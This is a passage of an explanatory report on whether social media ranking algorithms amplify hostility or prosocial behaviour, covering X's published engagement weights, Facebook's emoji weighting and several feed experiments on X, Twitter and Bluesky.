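# Should AI systems amplify the best human traits rather than the worst? The case of social networks

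## What would it mean for an AI system to amplify the best in people?

Social networks such as Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit use machine learning to choose which posts each user sees. Billions of people read these posts, and critics say the selection has encouraged hostility more than friendliness. A technology designed to amplify the best in people should instead strengthen liking, trust and cooperation between them without also strengthening hostility.

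A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a town has two rival football clubs, and a social network shows each club's supporters more of whatever their fellow supporters enjoy. Some of those posts offer lifts to away games or collect money for a sick member. Others mock the rival club. After a season, the supporters of each club like and help one another more, but they can hardly stand the rival club's supporters. Suppose instead that the network hides every post about football. That removes the mockery, but it also removes the offers of help and creates no new friendships.

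In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved posts with partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes far down volunteers' feeds on X (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). While scrolling, the volunteers reported about 5 points less anger and nearly 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale than a comparison group. Seeing less hostility that week did not measurably change their calm or excitement.

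### Some terms

A social network's recommender system selects and orders the posts in a user's feed. Most large platforms order the feed mainly by predicted engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines engagement as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, like, comment or repost, and includes time spent looking at it. This definition leaves out the spirit of the action, so a furious reply and a grateful one both count as engagement.

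The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives a practical reason for using signals as crude as clicks and likes. A company may care about advertising income, satisfied users or even civic life, but none of these goals helps much in deciding which post to show a particular person at a particular moment. Clicks and likes are available immediately for every post, so companies use them as proxies for the larger goals.

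A classifier is a model that scores a text for some quality, such as insult or compassion. Researchers need classifiers because nobody can read millions of posts. Many of the numbers in this field depend on where someone set the threshold, the score at which a text counts as insulting or compassionate.

The term "prosocial" comes from social psychology. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses it for behaviour meant to benefit others and strengthen relationships, such as cooperation, empathy and mutual aid. The paper also stretches the term considerably to cover posts that are informative, constructive, pro-democracy or divide-bridging. A reliable news report, for example, may be good for its readers even if it involves no act of kindness.

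### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification is a ratio: how much of a certain kind of content people see under one ranking, divided by how much they see under a baseline. Researchers usually subtract one and give the answer as a percentage:

$$A = \left(\frac{\text{exposure under the ranking}}{\text{exposure under the baseline}} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

A value of 0% means no difference, 100% means twice as much, and a negative value means people see less of it than they otherwise would.

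This form of the measure originated in work inside Twitter. When the company introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on a chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared how many people in each group came across the posts of elected politicians. In Canada, the ranked feed amplified the Conservatives as a group by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. But when the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no statistically significant link with party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap, so a party's combined reach is not the sum of its members' reach. Someone who hears only that "the algorithm amplifies Conservatives" can't tell which calculation the claim is based on.

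Exposure can also be measured as a share of the feed, in which case the starting level matters. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, each operated by a language model with a fixed persona. Every account read both the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Their classifier marked 3.9% of posts in the chronological feed as toxic, and the ranked feed amplified such posts by 39.2%, to roughly 5.4%. Political posts rose by only 14.2%, but because they started at 38.0%, the ranked feed added more than five political posts per hundred, compared with one or two toxic ones.

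The choice of baseline can even reverse the answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that in experiments Facebook and Instagram ran in 2020, a chronological feed raised the share of "untrustworthy" impressions (single showings of a post) by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Equivalently, the share on Facebook was about 41% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This doesn't show that ranking by engagement reduces such material, because Facebook had already built corrections for quality into its ranking. A feed ranked by engagement alone might have produced a quite different result.

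Chronological order is a convenient baseline but not a neutral one. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) point out in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* that it rewards whoever posts most often and does nothing to stop spam. On YouTube, a list of every new upload would be close to useless. *Lecture II* (2024), on the just distribution of attention, uses the example of a noticeboard outside a village store. Merely putting up the board amplifies everyone who pins a notice to it, compared with having no board. The lecture distinguishes this passive amplification, which comes from gathering an audience, from active amplification, which comes from distributing particular items to that audience. Disputes about ranking concern active amplification.

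The same three writers, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, later proposed a stricter definition in *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023). They define amplification as the change in distribution when one algorithm replaces another while user behaviour stays constant. They ask researchers to name the content, the baseline and the time horizon, and to count impressions instead of likes or shares, because users have little control over what a feed shows them.

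Behaviour is hard to hold constant because publishers and users adapt to changes in ranking. After Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers began posting sensational stories about crime, and in some experiments users took three to six months to adapt to a new ranking. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge a further complication in the X audit. The "For You" feed includes posts from accounts that the user does not follow, so their percentages combine the effect of the ordering with the effect of a wider pool of posts.

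### Content, behaviour and attitudes

So far, "amplify" has referred to content, meaning the posts people see. A feed might also change how people behave, for instance what they write and whether they insult or help one another. And it might change their attitudes, such as how much they like or trust a group. People who say social media "amplifies hatred" can mean any of these, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

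The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues shows that a large cut in one kind of content can come with only a small change in attitude and no detectable change in behaviour on the platform. Their change to the feed reduced exposure to the targeted posts by 91.2% compared with the control group. The volunteers' warmth toward the opposing party rose by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and their own reposts, likes, replies and new posts did not change by a statistically significant amount.

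Practitioners report much the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, who agreed that ranking changes can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment. They concluded that effects on attitudes are seldom large enough for a typical experiment to detect. Those effects may be absent or merely small, and a small effect on a very large population may still matter. Because the design goal is ultimately about readers, an audit that finds more toxic posts in a ranked feed still leaves open whether those readers became more hostile.

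### How to read the polarization figures

The attitude researchers in this field measure most often is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. It differs from ideological polarization, which is the distance between policy positions, because people can disagree about policy and still be on good terms. *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale* lists three usual ways to measure affective polarization: feeling thermometers, ratings of traits such as honesty, and questions about social distance, for example whether someone would be comfortable with a friend from the other party.

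A feeling thermometer asks people to rate a group from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither warm nor cold. The usual polarization score, as the University of Arizona defines it, is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, people who spoke to an interviewer gave the opposing party an average of 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). Respondents who filled in the survey themselves gave ratings about 6 to 8 points lower, presumably because people soften harsh opinions in front of a stranger. Ratings of one's own party have stayed fairly stable since the mid-1970s.

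A rating of 26 shows coolness toward a party, but it would take other questions to establish hatred. People who rate "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party" may also be thinking more of the party's leaders and activists than of anyone they know.

The gap between a person's ratings of her own party and the other party also doesn't show which rating changed. If she rates her own party 75 and the other 25, the gap is 50. It falls to 40 if she warms to the other party and rates it 35, but also if she cools toward her own party and rates it 65, even though she then likes neither party more. Both changes occurred in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a six-month field experiment in which the gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The two ratings are therefore more informative than the gap for judging whether a system strengthens liking without strengthening hostility.

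Many studies report effects in standard deviations instead of degrees. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average, and dividing an effect by it makes results from different scales easier to compare. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, conversations between supporters of opposing parties raised warmth toward the other side's voters by 9 degrees, or 0.34 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 26 degrees. At that rate, 0.1 standard deviations is between 2 and 3 degrees, and 0.03 is less than one. This conversion is rough and applies only to similar thermometer questions, not to indexes that combine several questions, which have their own spread.

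Researchers also translate degrees into years of national change. Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2.11 degrees with about three years of rising animosity. This conveys the size of an effect but not how long it lasts. By a similar calculation, the 9-degree effect of the conversations would equal reversing more than two decades of polarization, but the effect was gone three months later.

### Where the goal came from

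People wanted kinder technology before the present experiments began. Tristan Harris, a former ethicist at Google, called platforms that exploit human frailties "extractive" and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology to promote "regenerative" ones. Scientific American's *The Technology of Kindness* describes some small sites with similar aims. On ChangeAView, for example, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Such sites show that a different reward can sustain a different kind of conversation, but their users came looking for that conversation, unlike most people who open Facebook.

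Research on bridging applied the idea to the main feed. In Nieman Lab's *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (2023), Luke Thorburn and Aviv Ovadya argued for ranking that builds trust across divides, for instance by favouring posts that appeal to people who normally disagree. They wrote of steering platforms in a direction that "brings out the best in us." They also said that conflict drives much social and political change and that they wanted to make it constructive rather than abolish it. "Hostility" in the design goal should therefore not be taken to mean all disagreement, and a feed that silenced disagreement would not meet the goal.

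The idea still had not been tested on real feeds. In January 2024, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, promised $60,000 in prizes for new ranking algorithms and trials of up to five winners on Facebook, X and Reddit. The organisers planned to measure conflict, well-being and knowledge with about 1,500 people per algorithm, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. By the end of that year, the hope extended to AI in general. In *AI That Unites Us*, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, hoped for systems with prosocial values at their core and compared existing feeds to strip-mining machines.

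### Why social networks make a good test case

Recommendation algorithms probably shape people's online experience more than any other type of AI, as *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* suggests. They have done so for years, so there is a long record to study. Several platforms have kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, which gives researchers a comparison that few other AI products can offer.

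Outside researchers can now also test feed rankings without the company's help, using a browser extension that intercepts a feed as it loads, sends the posts to a server and reorders them. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues did this for 9,386 people and logged 196 million items that appeared in their feeds. The method works on desktop computers, but most people read social media on their phones. It also changes the feeds of only a few thousand volunteers. Writers and politicians have no reason to change what they post for so small an audience, so these trials cannot measure how they would respond if a platform changed everyone's feed.

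## How does a feed built for engagement choose what people see?

X's "For You" feed is the most useful public example of engagement-based ranking, because X publishes much of its code. The company released a first version in January 2026, extended it in May, and in August added the numbers that determine how much each kind of engagement counts. When someone opens the feed, the software gathers some posts, predicts what this person would do with each one, uses the predictions to score each post, and removes posts that break certain rules. How the person responds to the posts then affects their next feed.

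### Gathering posts

X can't score every post for every user, so the software first picks a few thousand candidates. Some come from accounts the user follows. A component called Thunder keeps those accounts' recent posts in memory so it can fetch them almost instantly.

The rest come from strangers. According to the documentation for X's code (X, 2026), Phoenix, the machine-learning part of the system, finds them by turning each user and each post into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. It multiplies the user's numbers by the corresponding numbers for a post and adds up the results. A high total suggests a good match. The user's list depends partly on her past engagement, so someone who often likes posts about gardening will receive gardening posts from strangers.

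The software then discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts she has blocked or muted. It also discards posts that contain words she has muted, however well they would have scored.

### Predicting what the user will do

For each remaining post, Phoenix estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. A like probability of 0.10 means that if X showed similar posts to similar users 100 times, it would expect about 10 likes. To make these estimates, Phoenix uses the post and a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model by Elon Musk's company xAI.

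The May documentation lists 15 actions. Eleven suggest interest: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, opening the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, sharing, lingering on the post, and following the author. The other four are pressing "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. The August version makes about sixty predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a code walkthrough whose author used AI to help read the code.

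X has removed all the hand-written rules about what makes a post relevant, so Phoenix learns this entirely from users' behaviour. If insults get replies, such a model will learn to predict replies to insults without a programmer telling it to favour them. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute, argues that the model has already learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The published code can't show whether that is true, because what the model has learned is stored in its trained parameters, not in the code.

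Phoenix also scores each post independently of the other candidates. This makes the scores consistent and lets X reuse them for a few minutes, but a post's score cannot reflect that it would be the tenth furious one in a row, so any correction for that has to come after scoring.

### The weighted sum

The next step combines the predictions into one score:

$$S = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the user takes action $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight that X gives that action. Actions such as likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Because the model predicts each action separately, rather than a single "relevance" score, X's engineers can change what the feed favours by editing a few weights.

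For most of 2026 outsiders did not know those numbers. PPC Land (2026) examined the January release and found the list of actions but no weights, training data or trained model. The May release added a small version of Phoenix that anyone could run. Then, on 13 August, X published the weights used in its live system. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report on a Russian technology site, gives these values:

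| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Click on an outside link | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Each weight in this list multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. Many people missed this when the list came out, so they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to explain the difference. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the score without a very large weight.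 Because the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how rare the action is, readers can't infer X's values from the weights alone.

### What is still secret

"Weights" can also mean the parameters inside a trained neural network, and those of the full Phoenix model are not public. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, lists other gaps, including the advertising auction, the instructions for the AI system that checks posts, and several cutoffs for removing posts. So an outsider who knew the predicted probabilities could now work out how X would rank two posts, but she can't obtain the probabilities X uses for real people.

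She also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check this.

The weights also change often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's AI-assisted reading of the code from early December, puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72. The code Twitter released in 2023 gave replies far more weight relative to likes. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet, so a reply was worth 54 likes. Twitter updated that code soon after release.

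### A worked example

Suppose that a feed has room for one more post and two candidates. One explains how to appeal against a parking fine. The other insults people who complain about parking fines. The model predicts that a certain user will like the helpful post with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.01. For the insulting post, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.03. (All these numbers are invented.) If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, the scores are:

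$$\text{helpful: } 1 \times 0.10 + 10 \times 0.01 = 0.20$$

$$\text{insulting: } 1 \times 0.04 + 10 \times 0.03 = 0.34$$

The insult ranks higher, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like the helpful post. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the helpful post ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to the insult's 0.07. The insult ranks higher only when a reply counts for more than three likes, because its lead in reply probability (0.02) is a third of the helpful post's lead in like probability (0.06).

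X's August weights have the same ratio of ten to one, so the insult would score higher there too, by 0.17 to 0.10, before counting negative actions. Reports have a weight of −234, so the insult would lose its lead if the user were more likely to report it than the helpful post by 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. That difference is small, but reports are rare. If a typical like probability is 0.05, a typical report probability is below 0.00005, and the insult would need at least six times that to lose its lead. The "not interested" button could have the same effect if the user were more likely to press it by about 16 in 10,000. The score of an annoying post therefore depends a good deal on whether people press one of these buttons, which lowers it, or argue with the post, which can raise it.

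### Adjustments and filters

After adding up a post's score, X adjusts it in several ways. If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, the post drops below every post with a positive total. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, and later posts keep less, but never below 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. In the example, that would reduce the score of a stranger's insult from 0.17 to about 0.13, still higher than the score of a helpful post from an account she follows.

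The software also sometimes boosts new posts by little-known authors, and it spaces out similar posts. It then selects 50 posts, of which about 35 reach the user. The extra posts leave room for a final filter, which removes deleted posts, spam and violent images.

This filter is stricter with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Mick reports that once X labels a post as an insult aimed at someone, the post no longer reaches the "For You" feeds of people who don't follow its author. The insulting post in the example might therefore score highest and still not appear in those feeds, though it would remain in the feeds of the author's followers. But the filter depends on a classifier recognising the insult, and much contempt is too indirect or too mild for a label.

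### Learning from the response

Whatever the user does next goes into her history. The next time the software builds a feed from scratch, it uses that history to find posts from strangers and to predict her actions. If she replies to three posts that infuriate her, those replies raise the predicted chance that she will reply to the next one. According to Antipov, a negative reaction also affects what X recommends to people who behave in similar ways.

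The feed can learn only from posts it has shown. If a user would have enjoyed long discussions about local history but never sees one, her record contains no sign of that interest. A feed that shows her mostly arguments can then seem to reflect her taste accurately.

X has begun to put more emphasis on attention. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk announced models that better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will finish reading it. In the August code, each predicted second of viewing had a weight of only 0.004, so it took 125 seconds to equal a like predicted with certainty. Viewing time usefully registers people who read without pressing anything, but it is a poor measure of their mood, since people also read insults to the end.

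### Facebook's experience with comments and anger

Facebook faced a version of this problem several years earlier. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The company wanted people to spend less time passively watching videos and more time talking with friends and family. It also had a commercial reason, because people had been commenting and posting less.

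The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post published details of the formula in 2021, based on internal documents. A like was worth one point. An emoji reaction, such as the heart or the angry face, was worth five, and so was a repost without added text. A substantial comment was worth 30, with adjustments for how closely the two people were connected. Under a formula with one point for a like and 30 for a comment, the insult about parking fines would have scored 0.94 and the other post 0.40.

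These numbers had some logic behind them. Writing a comment takes more effort than pressing "like", and friends comment on one another's posts. Choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than a like, so it may show a stronger response, but the formula gave the angry face the same five points as the heart.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists reported that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news. Other Facebook researchers found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reposts. These findings show that the extra points for anger went disproportionately to posts that Facebook did not want to promote. They do not prove that the weights caused people to see more of these posts, because such posts might attract angry reactions under any formula.

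Facebook reduced the value of emoji reactions in steps, first to four likes and later to one and a half. In September 2020 it cut the angry face to zero and set the heart and the sad face at two likes each. Internal tests found that people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and used Facebook as much as before. These tests are better evidence than the earlier correlations because Facebook changed the weight and observed what followed. They also suggest that a feed can keep its users without rewarding anger. But people also press the angry face in response to reports of real injustice, so those posts lost points too, a drawback the tests did not measure.

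### Replies in anger and replies in friendship

Facebook could stop rewarding the angry reaction because users labelled their own anger by choosing it. A written reply has no such label, so the weighted sum counts a furious reply as much as a grateful one.

*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) describes a study of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions, but people often replied to posts that conflicted with the values they had stated in a questionnaire. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, thinks these replies influenced the feed more than likes and other more common actions did. The study was observational, so it can't rule out other explanations, and X has rebuilt its ranking system since then.

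X has tried to separate good replies from bad ones by looking at who is involved. When two people follow each other, a predicted reply to an original post by one of them now has a weight of 20 instead of 5. This makes sense if friends mostly reply kindly. If the helpful post in the example came from a friend, it would score 0.25 and rank well above a stranger's insult. But the bonus doesn't depend on what the reply is likely to contain, so if both posts came from friends, the insult would rank higher, by 0.62 to 0.25, a wider margin than before.

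The November and December versions of the code contain a different correction, for posts that solicit engagement. According to X's documentation, a post labeled this way gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this rule is already in effect, because one of the switches is missing from the public code. The same release includes a 70% penalty for strangers' posts that get unusually many reposts or link clicks relative to likes. X calls this a "negativity" measure and has left it switched off.

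A more direct solution within the same formula would be to predict friendly and hostile replies as separate actions. Suppose the helpful post's 0.01 reply probability includes 0.009 for friendly replies, while the insult's 0.03 includes only 0.005. If friendly replies have a weight of 10 and hostile ones a weight of zero, the helpful post scores 0.19 and the insult 0.09. X would need a classifier that can tell the two kinds of reply apart, including when friends insult each other as a joke.

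## Do engagement-based feeds amplify hostility?

Three research teams have measured what engagement-based feeds show people. Two found more anger and hostility than in a chronological feed. The third found that X's feed favoured posts about order and tradition over posts about caring for others. All three teams collected their data in 2023 and 2024, so none tested the ranking system X uses now.

### Twitter in February 2023

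*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed and hid the page so they couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and answered the same questions about every tweet. Some people took part more than once, so the study collected 1,730 pairs of feeds between 11 and 27 February 2023.

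The questions covered the author's emotions, the reader's emotions and whether the tweet was political. For political tweets that leaned left or right, participants also judged whether the author expressed anger, frustration or hostility toward people on the opposite side, which the researchers call out-group animosity. Each participant rated both feeds, so differences between people can't explain the results. GPT-4, a language model, also labelled the tweets, and its labels gave broadly similar results.

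Among political tweets, 52% expressed anger and 38% expressed out-group animosity in the chronological feed, compared with 62% and 46% in the ranked feed. The ranked feed therefore amplified anger by about 19% and animosity by about 21%. Across all tweets, hostile ones made up an average of 8.5% of the chronological feed and 11.6% of the ranked feed, an amplification of 36%, according to an earlier version of the paper (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). This increase is larger, probably because the ranked feed also contained more political tweets. Someone who reads 30 tweets in a sitting, which another audit found to be typical, would see roughly one more hostile tweet in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed.

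Twitter's ranking favoured anger more than any other emotion the researchers asked about. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, which was about twice the difference for sadness or anxiety. The happiness they expressed did not differ measurably. Readers felt 0.27 standard deviations angrier, but also 0.12 happier. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since platforms pick rankings that bring people back. These feelings were faint in absolute terms. Readers' average anger rose from 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 ("not at all" angry) to 4 ("extremely").

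Participants also said the ranked tweets made them feel slightly worse about the other political side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). They gave these answers right after reading each tweet. Longer experiments have tested whether such reactions last.

The sample was younger than Twitter's users as a whole, and about three-quarters leaned left. The main political results held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately, although left-leaning users did not feel measurably better about their own side. The comparison may also understate how much ranking has changed Twitter over the years, because ranking may have made the chronological feed angrier too. People often follow accounts they found through the ranked feed, and writers may learn to produce whatever ranks well.

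### What users said they wanted

For every tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Milli and colleagues scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The ranked feed averaged slightly higher over all tweets (0.53 against 0.51) but lower for political tweets (0.47 against 0.52).

Twitter's internal tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. So the ranking kept people reading while showing them political tweets they valued slightly less than those they would have seen without it. But the political tweets it picked still averaged 0.47, well above zero, so participants wanted to see them on balance. Citing the study as proof that users reject such material overstates its findings.

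The researchers then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated, keeping the ten that participant most wanted to see. This "stated preference" feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and out-group animosity than Twitter's own selection, and more happiness.

However, almost all of the drop in animosity came from removing tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common as before.

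The stated-preference feed also showed fewer tweets from political opponents, which raises the risk of an echo chamber, a feed in which people mostly see views they already hold. Twitter's engagement ranking, by contrast, raised the share of political tweets from the other side from 11% to 16%, and the share from the reader's own side only from 48% to 50%. Compared with the engagement ranking, the stated-preference feed did not measurably improve how readers felt about their opponents.

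Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy. Participants had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they instead broke them in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, hostility fell considerably and readers did not see more from their own side. This was an exploratory calculation on a pool of only twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. The pool may have held too few civil tweets from opponents that readers would welcome, and a platform that can choose from thousands of posts might find more.

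### Three feeds on Bluesky

Outsiders can observe what a company's ranking algorithm produces, but they can't change it to see which part matters. Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles X, lets anyone write a ranking algorithm that users can choose as their feed. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) used this to run an experiment with 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans. They randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election.

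Participants agreed to log in twice a day, fill in a weekly survey, and like, share or write something at least three times a week. Of the 2,000 participants, 1,834 opened their assigned feed at least once and 1,475 completed the study. In each group, between 17% and 22% of those who had opened the feed dropped out, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

For the engagement-based feed, the software took the posts with the most engagement on Bluesky over the past day and the past week, then picked those similar to posts the participant had engaged with. It matched posts by their embeddings, as X does with posts from strangers, but without X's separate predictions and weights.

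Unlike the chronological feed on X, the one in this experiment used posts sampled from Bluesky's general public stream, so the baseline is close to an average of everything people wrote on Bluesky. Milli and colleagues, by contrast, compared Twitter's ranking with posts from accounts each user had chosen to follow.

The third feed, "diversified extremity", began like the engagement-based one and then adjusted the scores of political and social posts. It lowered the scores of toxic posts and raised those of constructive ones. It also lowered the scores of posts by "superposters", the roughly 1% of users who post more than five times in 24 hours. The purpose was to stop a loud minority from looking like the majority.

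A pilot in May 2024 gives an idea of how gentle the adjustment was. The researchers took two probabilities from a classifier, one that a post was toxic and one that it was constructive, and combined them with the number of likes:

$$S = \frac{0.965\,P(\text{toxic}) + 1.02\,P(\text{constructive})}{P(\text{toxic}) + P(\text{constructive})} \times \ln(\text{likes})$$

The formula lowered the score of a post rated certainly toxic and not at all constructive by 3.5%, and raised the score of a post with the opposite ratings by 2%. The toxic post would therefore need about 1,480 likes to tie with a constructive post that has 1,000. In the pilot, 4.3% of the most-liked posts were toxic, compared with 2.8% after the adjustment and 2.9% on Bluesky as a whole. Each simulated feed had only 250 posts, so the adjustment removed about four toxic posts. The live version used a similar weighted sum and added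 the penalty for superposters.

In Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, William Brady, who led the study, describes the third feed as a matter of representation and says "we're not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself." That is true of the rule about superposters, but the penalty for toxic language and the bonus for constructive language are decisions about content, and someone had to choose the classifier used to apply them.

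### What the feeds contained

*Detox for social media*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, reports that the engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and political content most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Moral outrage here means anger at something the writer considers wrong. Some of it is hostile to other people, and some is a reasonable response to an injustice.

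MediaCat's *Study: Taking the megaphone away from social-media loudmouths* reports that almost a quarter of posts across Bluesky during the study were political and about 6% were toxic. At the peak, 15.8% of the posts participants received from accounts they didn't follow were toxic, compared with 10.0% of the posts from accounts they did follow. Posts from strangers were more toxic in every week of the study. A platform may therefore increase hostility by adding strangers' posts to a feed, even before it changes the order. The diversified feed was less toxic than the engagement-based one for both kinds of account.

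The diversified feed was also supposed to contain more constructive posts, but Brady and colleagues found that it contained slightly fewer. They give two reasons. First, about a tenth of the posts that the classifier rated as constructive also expressed moral outrage, typically a reasoned argument followed by a sentence of indignation. The engagement-based feed amplified these posts along with other outrage. Second, the diversified feed penalized superposters, who wrote more toxic posts than other people but also scored higher for constructiveness, 0.19 on average against about 0.15 for everyone else in that feed. Penalizing them therefore also removed some constructive posts.

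The posts were labelled "toxic" by Google's Perspective API, which estimates whether readers would find a comment so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that they might leave the discussion. The label can cover posts that insult nobody. One of the researchers' own examples is a delighted message, full of swearing, about an improved interface for the graphics program Blender. After the experiment, the researchers noticed that another classifier, for content about social groups, agreed with human coders only 62% of the time. They replaced it with a language model that agreed 80% of the time, and the new results suggested that the original ones had understated the amplification of such posts.

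### Results that went against prediction

The researchers also tested whether a feed full of insults teaches people that insults are common and acceptable. Every week, they asked participants how much of Bluesky was toxic and how appropriate people there considered toxic political posts. The results were the opposite of what they expected. Before the election, participants with the engagement-based feed estimated the share of toxic posts to be 3.75 percentage points lower than those with the chronological feed did. They also thought that others on Bluesky found toxic political posts less appropriate, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and their own ratings of how appropriate such posts were were about 4 points lower. The differences in appropriateness persisted after the election, while the difference in perceived toxicity faded.

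Users of the diversified feed saw less toxicity than users of the engagement-based feed and rated toxic posts as somewhat more acceptable, by 3 to 4 points. This is consistent with the idea that people may become less tolerant of insults when they see more of them.

Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes the engagement-based feed as reducing people's ability to perceive social norms. The supplement's figures on toxic posts don't fit this description well. Before the election, the chronological group overestimated the share of toxic posts by about 33 percentage points and the engagement-based group by about 29, so the engagement-based group was slightly more accurate. The description fits the figures on appropriateness better. The chronological group overestimated other people's tolerance of toxic posts by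 about 2 points, and the engagement-based group underestimated it by about 3. Both groups' overestimates of the share of toxic posts were several times larger than any difference between the feeds.

People with the engagement-based feed engaged less with toxic posts (by 1.56 percentage points) and negative emotional posts (by 4.39 points) than the chronological group, which also contradicted Brady and colleagues' predictions. Only engagement with posts about social groups rose as predicted, by half a point. Engagement with posts expressing positive emotion, which they had also expected to rise, did not differ significantly. The diversified feed did not further reduce engagement with toxic posts. Its users engaged somewhat more with positive posts (by 2.13 points), but the difference was not statistically significant.

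Toxic engagement was so rare in this study that the researchers' usual statistical model failed, and they had to estimate the uncertainty another way. A small group of heavy users also wrote a disproportionate share of all posts on Bluesky. Most participants saw hostility in their feeds but did not take part in it.

The feeds made no detectable difference to how extreme people's positions were on six political issues, including abortion and gun control. Most of the estimated differences were within one point on a 100-point scale. The feeds also didn't change how often people logged in, and Northwestern University reports that people with the diversified and chronological feeds had a positive experience of the platform. A company will hesitate to adopt a calmer feed if it loses users. But the participants had promised to log in twice a day, so the login figures are weak evidence about what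 unpaid users would do.

### Which values X's feed favours

A feed can also fail people by leaving out what they care about. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the values expressed in users' feeds with the values each user said they held. It uses feeds collected in September and October 2024 from the 715 American X users whose replies were discussed earlier with X's weights.

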